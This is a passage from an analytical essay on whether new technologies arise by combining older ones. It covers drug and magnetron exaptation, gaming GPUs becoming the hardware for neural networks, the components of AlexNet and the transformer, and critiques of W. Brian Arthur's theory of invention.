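Patent codes can't test the composition claim, because they leave out the parts of an invention that aren't new. *Scientific Creativity*, an article on the psychology of discovery, cites a more direct test, an analysis of 100 discoveries and 100 inventions that broke every one of them down into a combination. But the analysis defined combination so broadly that it included Einstein's special theory of relativity, as a combination of mental representations, and it is hard to think of an invention that would not fit that definition.

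The records bear on the origin claim because they show that inventors mostly work with familiar elements, often in new combinations. But a list of parts, like a finished jet engine, doesn't show whether the inventor joined several earlier technologies or added one feature to a single earlier device.

The accumulation claim has the most support, which comes from the patents that followed Clancy's combinations and from the drug firms that had used more functional groups. Both results are correlations, but they link an existing stock of knowledge to later inventions.

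This evidence barely tests the claim that invention accelerates. Each patent can add at most one new combination to Youn and colleagues' count, so the count can't grow faster than the number of patents for long, however quickly the possible combinations multiply. The number of patents depends on how many people are inventing and how often they file. Clancy's estimate of how many later applications each patent prompts comes closer to testing the claim, and the estimated number has been falling for decades.

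## How do components come to do jobs they were not designed for?

Patent codes record what went into an invention, but not what people later do with it. Some components matter most in a job their designers never had in mind. For example, Lee de Forest wanted the triode to detect radio signals, and engineers later used it to build computers. Biologists call this exaptation when it happens in living things, and technology researchers have borrowed the word.

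Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed the term "exaptation" for features that help an organism now but that natural selection did not build for their current role. They kept "adaptation" for features that selection did build for that role. Their main example is a common account of feathers, which they do not vouch for. In this account, feathers first evolved to keep an animal warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects, and only later did they help it fly. At each stage, an adaptation for one job became an exaptation for the next. A feature can also start with no job at all. Darwin noted that the unfused joints in a young mammal's skull help it through birth, but that young birds and reptiles, which only need to get out of an egg, have them too.

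Some biologists see no need for the word "exaptation". *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) points out that penguins' wings are older structures that selection modified for swimming, and argues that a change of function needs no new term. The complaint is reasonable, since most adaptations probably began as something else. In technology, though, the word is useful for asking whether anyone would have developed a component for its later use.

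Dew, Sarasvathy and Venkataraman (2004), in *The economic implications of exaptation*, applied the idea to technology and argued that exaptation is an important source of new markets. *Exaptation as source of creativity, innovation, and diversity* (Andriani and Cattani, 2016) includes the example of the microwave oven, which began as the magnetron in a radar set. In 1945 Percy Spencer, an engineer at the military contractor Raytheon, found that a magnetron had melted a candy bar in his pocket. Raytheon introduced an oven two years later. Probably no one would have paid to develop the magnetron just to heat food.

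Arthur and Polak's program had to reward simpler circuits to reach complex ones. With exaptation, in which a component takes on a job it was not designed for, the rewards for earlier steps can come from an unrelated market.

### Counting new uses of old drugs

To measure exaptation, researchers need a rule for what counts as a new function. For example, children who throw a cake tin to each other may or may not have given it a new function. In *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving*, Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio count a new use only if it creates or changes a market. By this rule, the tin becomes an exaptation once people buy it as a flying toy, regardless of what anyone intended.

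They applied the rule to 83 drugs that American regulators approved between 1998 and 2000. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, but doctors may prescribe it for others, so the approved uses provide a clear baseline. By 2013 the drugs had gained 430 new uses. Two coders examined how each drug worked and which diseases it treated, and judged whether the new market differed from the original one. The researchers also ruled out uses that had appeared in publications before the drug went on sale. They classed 179 of the new uses, or 42 per cent, as exaptations.

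The figure depends a good deal on judgement. Andriani and colleagues also tried a more mechanical method, which measured how far apart the old and new diseases were in a standard medical classification. The two methods gave different results for 82 uses, nearly one in five.

The average of 2.2 exaptations per drug is also misleading, because 46 of the drugs had none and one, thalidomide, had 45. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and was withdrawn in 1962 after it caused severe malformations in babies. In 1964 a doctor gave it to a patient with a very painful complication of leprosy, hoping only to sedate him, and the complication cleared up. Doctors have since used it against many other conditions, including a bone marrow cancer. They have also had since the 1950s to find new uses for it, much longer than for most of the other drugs.

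About 95 per cent of the radical new uses, those that provided a new or much better treatment for a poorly treated disease, were exaptations. But the study's percentages imply only about 20 radical uses, seven of them for thalidomide.

Exaptation can also reveal a phenomenon that nobody had used before. Arthur regards such phenomena as the source of wholly new components. Doctors treating tuberculosis with the drug Marsilid noticed that it made patients euphoric. It became the first antidepressant, and its effect led researchers to study how chemical signals in the brain influence mood.

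Marsilid is a difficult case for Arthur's claim that new technologies arise by combining existing ones, because the new treatment came from matching an existing drug to a different need, without combining it with anything. Arthur could fairly reply that the treatment works by a new principle and so counts as a new technology, but that would mean some new technologies arise without a new combination of parts.

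Drugs may be unusually prone to exaptation. A molecule that circulates through the body can affect many processes besides the one its designers intended, and doctors can try it on another disease without altering it. Andriani and colleagues expect similar patterns in other industries but call this speculative. Exaptation can also occur in a component that engineers keep redesigning, such as the graphics processor.

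### The same arithmetic for games and neural networks

A game stores a car or a character as thousands of small triangles. To turn the object, the computer has to recalculate the position of every corner. In two dimensions, a turn of about 37 degrees uses these formulas:

new x = 0.8x − 0.6y

new y = 0.6x + 0.8y

A corner at (10, 5) therefore moves to (5, 10), which takes four multiplications and two additions (counting the subtraction as an addition). The other corners need the same steps with different numbers, and no corner's calculation depends on another's result, so a chip with enough simple arithmetic units can move them all at once.

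Real games work in three dimensions and typically use 16 multiplications per corner. A scene with a million corners, redrawn 60 times a second, needs almost a billion multiplications a second before the chip colours any pixels.

In a neural network layer with two inputs and two units, each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds the results. If the first unit has weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the second has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the inputs are 10 and 5, the units produce 5 and 10 by the same arithmetic that moved the corner. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, the layer needs a million multiplications for each example. Training also involves calculating how to change the weights, but this too is mostly multiplications and additions that a chip can do in parallel.

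An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few cores that each work quickly through a varied list of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simpler units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers. Both of the calculations above are matrix multiplications, so anyone who knew both fields could have predicted that a GPU would suit neural networks, though nobody could have predicted Marsilid's effect on mood in this way.

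### From shaders to CUDA

The shared arithmetic was of limited use while the chip's wiring fixed most of the steps for drawing a picture. In 2001 Nvidia's GeForce 3 let game developers write short programs, called shaders, that controlled how the chip processed corners and pixels. A year later, ATI's Radeon 9700 could run longer pixel programs using floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values than the whole numbers earlier chips had used for colours. Game developers wanted these features for more realistic light and shadow, but scientists also needed floating-point numbers for most of their calculations.

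Researchers still had to express their problems as graphics tasks. They stored data as textures (images that a game wraps around objects), wrote the calculation as a program for colouring pixels, and read the answer from the finished image. In *GPU Implementation of Neural Networks*, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung (2004) used this method on a Radeon 9700 Pro to run a text-detection network about 20 times as fast. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard (2005) reported a speed-up of just over three times for a small network.

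Buck had also worked at Stanford on Brook, a programming language that hid the graphics from the user. He then joined Nvidia and helped to create CUDA, which the company announced in November 2006 and released the next year. CUDA let people program a GPU in a version of the widely used language C, without framing their calculations as graphics tasks.

Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng used graphics processors to train neural networks up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009). Training a network with 100 million adjustable numbers took about a day instead of several weeks.

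Speed-ups like this depend partly on how well the CPU program is written. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Victor Lee and colleagues at Intel (2010) carefully optimised 14 kinds of calculation for both a GPU and a newer four-core CPU, and found the GPU only about 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel sold CPUs and had an interest in this result, but it is fair to object that a comparison favours the GPU if its program has been tuned more carefully than the CPU's. The GPU's practical advantage in 2009 was probably well below 70-fold for the minority of researchers willing to spend months tuning a CPU program.

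*Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Dan Cireşan and colleagues, 2010) showed that the extra speed could improve accuracy. The team used an old type of network and training method, but made the network much larger and trained it on a constant supply of slightly distorted digits. It misread only 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. A GPU made the main training calculations about 40 times as fast. Training the best network took nearly five days, and at a fortieth of the speed it would have taken about six months. Two years later, the image-recognition network AlexNet was also trained on gaming cards.

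People who bought games had covered much of the cost of developing these chips. In the early 2000s, neural-network researchers were far too small a market to pay for a chip of their own.

### How much of it was accidental?

Nvidia planned part of the GPU's move beyond games, so calling the GPU an exaptation is incomplete. The first CUDA chips had a small memory, included mainly for general computing, that let arithmetic units share intermediate results. By 2008 Nvidia had added circuits for high-precision arithmetic, which scientists use and games hardly need. It put these features into ordinary gaming cards, although most buyers had no use for them. This was a costly bet that people outside gaming would find uses for the chips.

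Whether the graphics chip's new uses count as exaptation depends on the part of the chip. The parallel multipliers were designed for graphics, and researchers exapted them for science and neural networks. CUDA and its supporting circuits were designed for general computing. Their use in neural networks was closer to exaptation, because few people in 2006 expected neural networks to become an important market. Under the rule that Andriani and colleagues used for drugs, the whole change would count as exaptation, because the rule does not depend on the designers' intentions.

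Nvidia made its chips easier to try in new settings, and users did much of the searching for new uses, so the company did not have to guess which use would succeed. Andriani and colleagues recommend a similar policy to companies in general, reasoning that a product has far more users than designers.

Once neural networks had become a market for chips, engineers began designing chips specifically for them. In 2013 Google projected that growing use of neural networks, for example in voice search, could double the computing its data centres had to do. It developed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and began using it in 2015. The first version had a grid of 65,536 multipliers that passed numbers directly to their neighbours, which reduced the need to fetch them from memory. Unlike a GPU, it could not draw video game graphics. Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google (2017) reported in *In-Datacenter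 Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that the TPU ran trained networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as a CPU or GPU of the same period.

In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third grid to the result. Each core does 64 multiplications at once. Nvidia listed the peak speed of its V100 chip as about 125 trillion operations a second with tensor cores and about 16 trillion for ordinary single-precision arithmetic. Some of the gain came from multiplying numbers at lower precision, which neural networks can usually tolerate but many scientific calculations cannot. These circuits are adaptations in Gould and Vrba's sense, because engineers built them for the job they now do.

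Nvidia has since included tensor cores in its gaming cards, where they run DLSS, software that uses a neural network to generate part of the picture. According to PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI, it no longer sees gaming GPUs*, Nvidia calls the newest version of DLSS its biggest graphics breakthrough since 2018.

Nvidia's income has followed the change of use. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent, of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The company no longer publishes a separate figure for gaming. In May 2026 it merged PCs and consoles into a category that also covers workstations, robots and cars, as Law (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Parks PC And Console Gaming Under “Edge Computing”*. That category brought in $8.2 billion in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates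 $20 billion*.

In the year to January 2026, the last full year with a separate gaming figure, gaming brought in $16.0 billion of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue, or about 7 per cent (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, 2026). Ten years earlier, gaming had accounted for more than half of revenue and data centres for about 7 per cent.

### The hardware lottery

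If neural networks owe part of their success to chips designed for games, other approaches may have failed because no suitable chip happened to exist. Sara Hooker (2020) makes this argument in *The Hardware Lottery*. The title is her term for when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are her main example of an idea that first lost the lottery and then won it. Researchers had the basic methods for training multi-layer networks by the end of the 1980s, but these methods came to dominate AI only after 2012. Most computers in the intervening decades were designed to carry out instructions one after another, which suited programs built from explicit logical rules much better than neural networks.

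The lottery may now work against newer ideas. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Paul Barham and Michael Isard, 2019) describes the difficulty of running capsule networks, which are meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They ran slowly on GPUs and TPUs because their central calculation does not break down neatly into the standard operations that those chips perform fast.

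It is hard to know how often good ideas lose in this way. Capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Neural networks also needed large collections of labelled images, so hardware can't account for the whole delay before 2012. A fairer test would compare how much two designs learn from the same number of calculations. If one learns more but loses only because each of its calculations takes longer, hardware is probably the cause.

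"Lottery" also exaggerates the role of luck, because researchers know which chips they have and can design for them. For example, language networks before 2017 usually read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. That year, researchers introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, partly because it could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel, which made much better use of GPUs.

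This makes the early choice of hardware harder to reverse. Researchers favour ideas that run well on existing chips, and chip designers then improve the operations those ideas use. Arthur and Polak's program could freely replace an early favourite, but by Hooker's figures a new generation of chip costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two or three years to develop. An idea that needs a different kind of chip therefore usually has to show promise on unsuitable hardware before anyone will pay for a better chip.

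## Was the deep learning breakthrough a recombination of older parts?

Graphics processors were only one part of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and started the current boom in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's top five guesses. The winning entry got 15.3 per cent of the images wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single AlexNet got 18.2 per cent wrong and would still have won.

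### Taking AlexNet apart

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each of a network's weights would change its error, working backward from the last layer to the first. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect a similar edge anywhere else. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Older units used S-shaped curves that flatten at both ends, where learning becomes very slow.

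A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Dropout reduces overfitting by switching off about half the units in a layer at random for each training example, so no unit can rely on particular others.

| Component | Origin | Contribution to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Well known since 1986 | Guides the adjustment of all 60 million weights |
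| Convolutional layers | In use with backpropagation by 1990 | Removing a middle one makes the single best guess wrong about 2 points more often |
| Rectified linear units | Nair and Hinton, 2010 | A smaller test network learned six times as fast |
| Dropout | Hinton and colleagues, 2012 | Prevents substantial overfitting, but doubles the training steps |
| ImageNet data set | Deng and colleagues, 2009 | Supplies 1.2 million labelled training images |
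| Two graphics processors | Gaming cards | Make room for a larger network, with a five-guess error 1.2 points lower |

Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested two smaller features. Scaling down a unit's output when its neighbours were very active cut the five-guess error by 1.2 points, and summarising overlapping regions of a layer's output instead of separate ones cut it by 0.3. The gains from these two features and the second graphics card add up to 2.7 points, but a single AlexNet beat the runner-up by 8. Tests like these can't measure how much the most important parts contributed, because a network without backpropagation or training images would learn nothing.

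Most of AlexNet's parts already existed, which fits Arthur's claim about how technologies originate. But by 1990, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. AlexNet could be seen as a much larger version of that network with several improvements. Arthur's test for a new technology requires a new principle, and AlexNet's principle was over twenty years old.

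The case for novelty is stronger for image recognition as a field. The runner-up relied on image features that people had designed by hand, while AlexNet learned its own features from examples. That is closer to redomaining, since a different family of components now served an old purpose.

### The transformer took a part away

Five years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a way to translate text. Most of the best translation programs were then recurrent networks, which read text word by word and made poor use of graphics processors. They carried a summary of the sentence forward as they read, but tended to lose information from earlier words. Researchers had added a mechanism called attention to deal with this loss (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

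Attention connects words directly, however far apart they are. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each word, all of them lists of numbers. To update a word, it compares that word's query with every key, which gives a score for each word in the sentence. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

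Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values for all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If two words have scores of 2 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 10 and 20, their weighted average is about 11.2.

Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, proposed replacing the recurrent network with attention. The transformer's other main parts came from work of the previous three years.

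| Component | Origin | Contribution to the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Translation networks, 2014 | Passes information between words; eight parallel copies beat a single one by 0.9 points |
| Encoder and decoder | Translation networks, 2014 | The encoder processes the original sentence and the decoder writes the translation |
| Residual connections | Image recognition, 2016 | Add each layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train |
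| Layer normalisation | Ba and colleagues, 2016 | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range |

In English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on the BLEU scale, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, scored 26.4 and took more than three times as much computation to train. Vaswani and colleagues reported no tests without residual connections or layer normalisation, so evidence of how much these two parts matter has to come from other work.

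The transformer is a better example of Arthur's origin claim than AlexNet because it combined parts from translation and image recognition within about a year of the newest ones appearing. The decisive step, however, was removing recurrence, which an inventor looking only for parts to add would have missed. Arthur could reply that the remaining parts still formed a new combination. The transformer also used attention to replace the recurrent network it had previously supported, which resembles exaptation.

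Removing recurrence created two problems. The network no longer had information about word order, so its inventors added numbers that mark each word's position. It also compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

### A recipe from 2026

Engineers have worked ever since to reduce the computing resources that long texts require. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, described its latest solution in its September 2026 report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

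Much of the design comes from earlier work. The model is still a transformer and still uses a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each piece of text. Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's inventors, had co-written a paper on a version of this earlier in 2017. The part that processes images adapts a 2021 design. DeepSeek says the later stages of training involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that the important changes there were in the data.

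Most of the new parts reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier text so that it doesn't have to recompute them. DeepSeek-V4, the previous model, had already compressed this store by merging neighbouring entries (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash also shares the store between layers and keeps it at lower numerical precision, so the main part of the store needs about a quarter of the memory it did in the smaller V4 model.

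V4.1-Flash also splits its 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder, so most of the input can skip much of the computation in the second half. DeepSeek based this on YOCO, a 2024 design. It reports that making the text 256 times as long increases the computation for each new piece of text by only a quarter.

This looks more like the development of an existing technology than the origin of a new one. DeepSeek brought in a few ideas from elsewhere but mostly modified V4, which had kept several parts of V3. DeepSeek also credits the model's performance partly to better training data, which wouldn't appear in a list of architectural parts.

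### What a list of parts leaves out

A neural network learns its most useful features during training. AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges and patches of colour that no engineer had designed. The network was split across two graphics cards, and the filters on one mostly ignored colour while those on the other mostly responded to it. This division appeared in every training run, apparently because the cards exchanged information only at certain layers. Combining older parts explains how researchers built a network that could learn, but the network's abilities also depend on what it learned.

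A parts list also leaves out the work of finding settings that make the parts function together. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced the size of their weight adjustments by hand whenever progress stopped. Niki Parmar tuned and evaluated "countless model variants" of the transformer. This work takes the kind of craft knowledge that Arthur considers essential to invention.

### Scale as a rival explanation

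A rival explanation is that the breakthrough came mostly from computing power. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this mainly to computation getting cheaper, and says most researchers have worked as if the amount available were fixed. AlexNet fits this argument because it beat hand-designed features with a general learning method. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger data sets.

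The two explanations can be compared by measuring how much computation each improvement saves. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain, partly by undoing improvements one at a time in small transformers. Most of the improvements cut computation by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate savings would give a 21.7-fold gain over a recurrent network, but the measured gain from all the improvements combined was only 7.9-fold. Parts that help individually can therefore save much less computation in combination than their separate results suggest.

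Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with recurrent networks at different levels of performance. The recurrent network needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, this trend gives a factor of about 352. Dividing computation better between the size of the network and the amount of training text gives another factor of 3.7, and everything else gives a factor of about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that basis, the switch to transformers and the better division of computation account for 88 per cent of the total.

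The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the largest network they trained, which had only 29 million weights. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, though better data might explain part of the gap. Still, the transformer's growing advantage suggests that the effects of scale and recombination are hard to separate. The largest single gain came from a new arrangement of parts, but most of that gain appeared only once developers could afford very large training runs.

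*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

If an AI system's algorithms have a quality of 10 and the computation used to train it is 5, its capability is 25. Doubling the quality of the algorithms changes nothing, but doubling the computation raises capability to 100. The pattern could have another cause, according to the same work. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scale because they knew that computing budgets were growing. If budgets had stayed small, they might have found more improvements that work on small networks.

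Data is a third candidate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models using combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent. Patel and Han warn that this comparison probably undervalues the designs, because many of them were meant to keep very large training runs stable and affordable. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text.

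### Are scaling laws a new phenomenon?

Arthur holds that wholly new components come from capturing phenomena, so one could try to fit scale into his theory by treating its effects as a phenomenon. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls in a regular way as computation grows. A common form of this relationship is:

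loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

C is now the amount of computation, L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation was used, and a and b are constants. Gundlach and colleagues found that b is about 0.093 for transformers, so using ten times as much computation removes about a fifth of the loss above L₀.

Developers use this regularity much as engineers use a physical effect, measuring it on small networks and then using it to plan large ones. Kaplan and colleagues misjudged how to divide computation between network size and the amount of training text, partly because their networks were small. A 2022 study corrected the division, producing the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

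But metal reflects radio waves whether or not anyone builds a radar set, while b depends on the network's design and training text. In this respect, scaling laws are more like Moore's Law, a regularity in the performance of things people make. Arthur's definition still includes them, since he counts effects from logic and behaviour. But the laws appeared too late to explain AlexNet or the transformer, although Krizhevsky and colleagues had already noticed that larger networks did better.

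### Why 2012 and not 1995?

If AlexNet's basic method existed by 1990, something else must explain the delay. Rectified linear units and dropout were not part of the usual method in 1995, but neither required new equipment. The sixfold speed-up from rectified linear units equals about two and a half doublings of computing speed, or roughly five years of progress under Moore's Law. Using them earlier might have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years, but probably not by the full seventeen years between 1995 and AlexNet.

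Computing power was a much larger obstacle. AlexNet needs about 1.4 billion calculations to classify one image, and about three times as many to learn from it. Training took ninety passes through 1.2 million images, or around 5 × 10^17 calculations. A desktop computer doing 100 million calculations a second, which was fast for 1995, would have needed about 150 years. The fastest supercomputer of that year could in principle have finished in about a month, but researchers need many runs to find good settings, and nobody was likely to give them a supercomputer for that. By 2012 they could do a run in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

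The other obstacle was data. Until shortly before AlexNet, most collections of labelled images contained only tens of thousands of pictures. Even with 1.2 million images, AlexNet overfitted badly without dropout and slightly altered copies of the pictures. ImageNet itself combined earlier technologies, since its makers collected photographs from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Neither source was available on that scale in 1995. This fits the accumulation claim well, because the missing component could not be built until earlier ones were in place.

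Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the breakthrough to cheap chips and large data sets. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the chips and data sets arrived so close together that the timing can't show which mattered more. Researchers could separate their effects by training a 1990 network design on ImageNet with modern chips, and by training AlexNet on a data set of the size available in 1995.

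The computing power needed also depended on what researchers knew. A 2020 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that, by 2019, better methods had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. With those methods and the ImageNet data, the 1995 desktop would have needed a little over three years instead of 150, and the supercomputer less than a day. But researchers developed many of those methods by experimenting on cheap, fast chips that nobody had in 1995.

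## Does the combinatorial account explain invention or only redescribe it?

The main objection to Arthur's theory is that people can describe anything with parts as a combination once it exists, so the description rules out almost nothing. Anyone can now list the older components in AlexNet, but the same exercise works on a violin or a tax return.

Dan Gordon makes this objection in Issues in Science and Technology. He judges a theory by the predictions it allows and the rival theories it refutes, and he asks whether anyone before Arthur had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies and from natural phenomena. Probably nobody had, but the writers who applied Darwin to technology thought that new kinds of device arise through small changes, and Arthur's claim about origins contradicts them.

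Michael Alexander's review of the book in *Science* was kinder. In extracts that the blogger JAD (2010) published, he admits that Arthur's first principle "may seem self-evident" to readers who use instruments such as spectrometers, but he values the unfamiliar view it gives of larger things, such as a naval carrier group as a technology made of ships. JAD comments that the book's worth depends on what Arthur builds on his postulates, not on the postulates themselves. That seems the right standard, and some of the four claims meet it better than others.

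### What would count against each claim?

Hardly anything could count against the composition claim. Arthur already allows for devices with no parts, such as the rivet, which would otherwise be counterexamples, and his definition of technology covers almost any part that does a job.

The origin claim is more open to refutation. It would be false if historians listed a hundred technologies that work by a new principle, without first looking at how they arose, and then found that most had grown in small steps from one ancestor. But Arthur's wording makes the claim hard to test. In his 2009 talk, he says that the components of new technologies "already existed (or could be constructed from things that existed)". Given the words in brackets, a component that did not yet exist never counts against the claim, because the inventor could make it from things that did. A stricter version would count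 only components that existed when the inventor started work and that ended up in the product.

The accumulation claim would be doubtful if new devices rarely contained recent ones, or if inventors who lost access to recent components kept inventing at the same rate. Harsh's simulation was consistent with the claim, since his program did much worse when he made it discard parts.

The acceleration claim has the clearest test and has done worst. American research effort has risen for decades, but growth has not sped up. Defenders of the claim can still say that the takeoff lies ahead, because the TAP equation eventually produces one for almost any success rate. That prediction is very hard to refute because it has no date.

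### Why these parts and not others?

Even if new technologies come from combinations, a theory of invention still has to explain why inventors try so few of the possible ones and still succeed. In *Technology*, Felin and Singell raise this objection to *Explaining Technology*, a 2023 book in which Koppl and others develop the TAP model. Fifty components have more than a quadrillion possible combinations, and a person who evaluated one a minute would need over two billion years to evaluate them all.

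Koppl and his co-authors describe inventors as tinkerers who proceed by trial and error. They note that nobody at the Wrights' workshop tried to make an aeroplane out of mustard seeds, an ink pot and a locomotive, but their equation doesn't explain why. In the equation, the chance that people will consider a set of items depends only on how many items it contains, so a glider, an engine and a propeller get the same chance as a locomotive, an ink pot and a mustard seed. This matters little for predicting how many inventions a society will make, which requires only an average, but it leaves unexplained how anyone arrived at the aeroplane.

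Felin and Singell argue that people use theories, meaning beliefs about what causes what, to choose what to combine. By 1901 the Wrights had divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. Otto Lilienthal's published figures for lift did not match the behaviour of their gliders, so they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing surfaces. They also came to think of a propeller as a rotating wing, and concluded from this that a ship's propeller would be unsuitable and that their wing data could help them design a better one.

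The Wright brothers' notes and letters survive, so Felin and Singell are not simply reading a plan back into a success. But their two main cases, the Wrights and Guglielmo Marconi, are both successes, and they don't compare them with inventors who reasoned just as carefully and failed. Marconi also fits their account less well than the Wrights do. He tested 300 to 400 kinds of metal filings before he found a good mixture for his radio detector, which looks a lot like tinkering. In 1901 he tried to send a radio signal across the Atlantic, although most physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and not follow the Earth's curve. He guessed that the waves might hug the surface or bounce off the atmosphere. If a guess that the experts rejected counts as a theory, it is hard to imagine an inventor without one, and "theory" starts to exclude as little as "combination" does.

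Penicillin is a better comparison, because Tyndall and Gratia had seen the mould's effect before Fleming, but only Fleming pursued it as a treatment. Felin and Singell argue that he recognised its relevance because he already had the problem of infection in mind. The other two men had the same mould, so its availability can't explain the difference.

The guiding theory need not be scientific. Nightingale (2014), in *What is Technology?*, points out that steam engines were in wide use before thermodynamics, and that the Wrights flew before anyone had developed aerodynamics. Doctors used xenon as an anaesthetic in the 1950s, when chemists thought it was completely inert. People can know how to produce an effect without knowing why it occurs. This is compatible with Felin and Singell's account of the Wrights, since an inventor can use a table of measured lift to choose a wing without knowing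 why air holds it up.

Arthur has a good reply to the selection problem, because he never claimed that inventors combine things at random. He says they start from a need or an effect and look for a principle that connects the two. Gary Starkweather, for instance, considered other ways of forming an image, such as writing on cathode-ray screens, before he settled on the laser. He wanted something that a computer could control and that could draw finely on a copier drum, and this requirement ruled out nearly all existing components before he had tested any.

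The selection problem is therefore much more serious for the TAP equation than for Arthur. But Arthur's reply relies on the need and the principle to explain invention. The existing stock determines what Starkweather could have used, and only the problem he was solving explains his choice. Felin and Singell think the two kinds of explanation belong together, much as biologists explain a trait both by its evolutionary history and by the genes that produce it in an individual animal. They warn that without an account of how people choose, combination "risks becoming a post hoc description of outcomes".

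### Inventions that fit badly

Felin and Singell also mention the pitfall, a hole that prehistoric hunters dug to trap large animals. The hunters made it by removing earth, and their digging tools did not become part of the trap. It is more natural to say that they used gravity, although one could call the digging stick a parent of the pit, as Arthur does with the processes that purify penicillin. The transformer is an easier case for Arthur because, although its inventors removed the recurrent network, the remaining parts still formed a new arrangement.

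Refinements of a single device raise a different difficulty. Koppl and colleagues define technological change as "combining or modifying earlier goods", and their sum over combinations begins with sets of one good. Their examples are Paleolithic hand axes and the axes that Americans improved in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. A combination of one good is just a modification of it, which is Darwin's mechanism. They openly include modification, but a model that includes both processes can't show that combination is more important.

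Arthur doesn't need this stretch, because his account is more complicated than "technology evolves by combination" and treats refinement separately. Aronson (2010), reviewing the book for the *International Journal of Communication*, lists four mechanisms in it: solutions that accumulate from ordinary engineering, inventions based on a new principle, improvement by replacing or adding internal parts, and the rise of whole new domains.

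Arthur also treats the discovery of phenomena as a separate source of novelty. When Röntgen found X-rays, he already had the tube that produced them and the photographic plates that recorded them. The novelty was in what the tube turned out to emit. Arthur can accept this case without stretching the meaning of "combination", but doing so weakens the theory somewhat. If new technologies can come from combining parts or capturing effects, and old ones can improve by modification, the theory doesn't rule out much.

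The stricter version of the origin claim does rule out some inventions. The laser printer fits it, since the computer, the laser and the copier all existed beforehand and became part of the machine. The pitfall and the improved axe don't fit, and neither does Marsilid, the tuberculosis drug that became an antidepressant. On this reading, the claim can only be that most new kinds of technology begin as combinations. That would be worth knowing, but the counts from patent and drug records don't separate new principles from improvements, so they can't establish it.

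### Ingenuity, money and institutions

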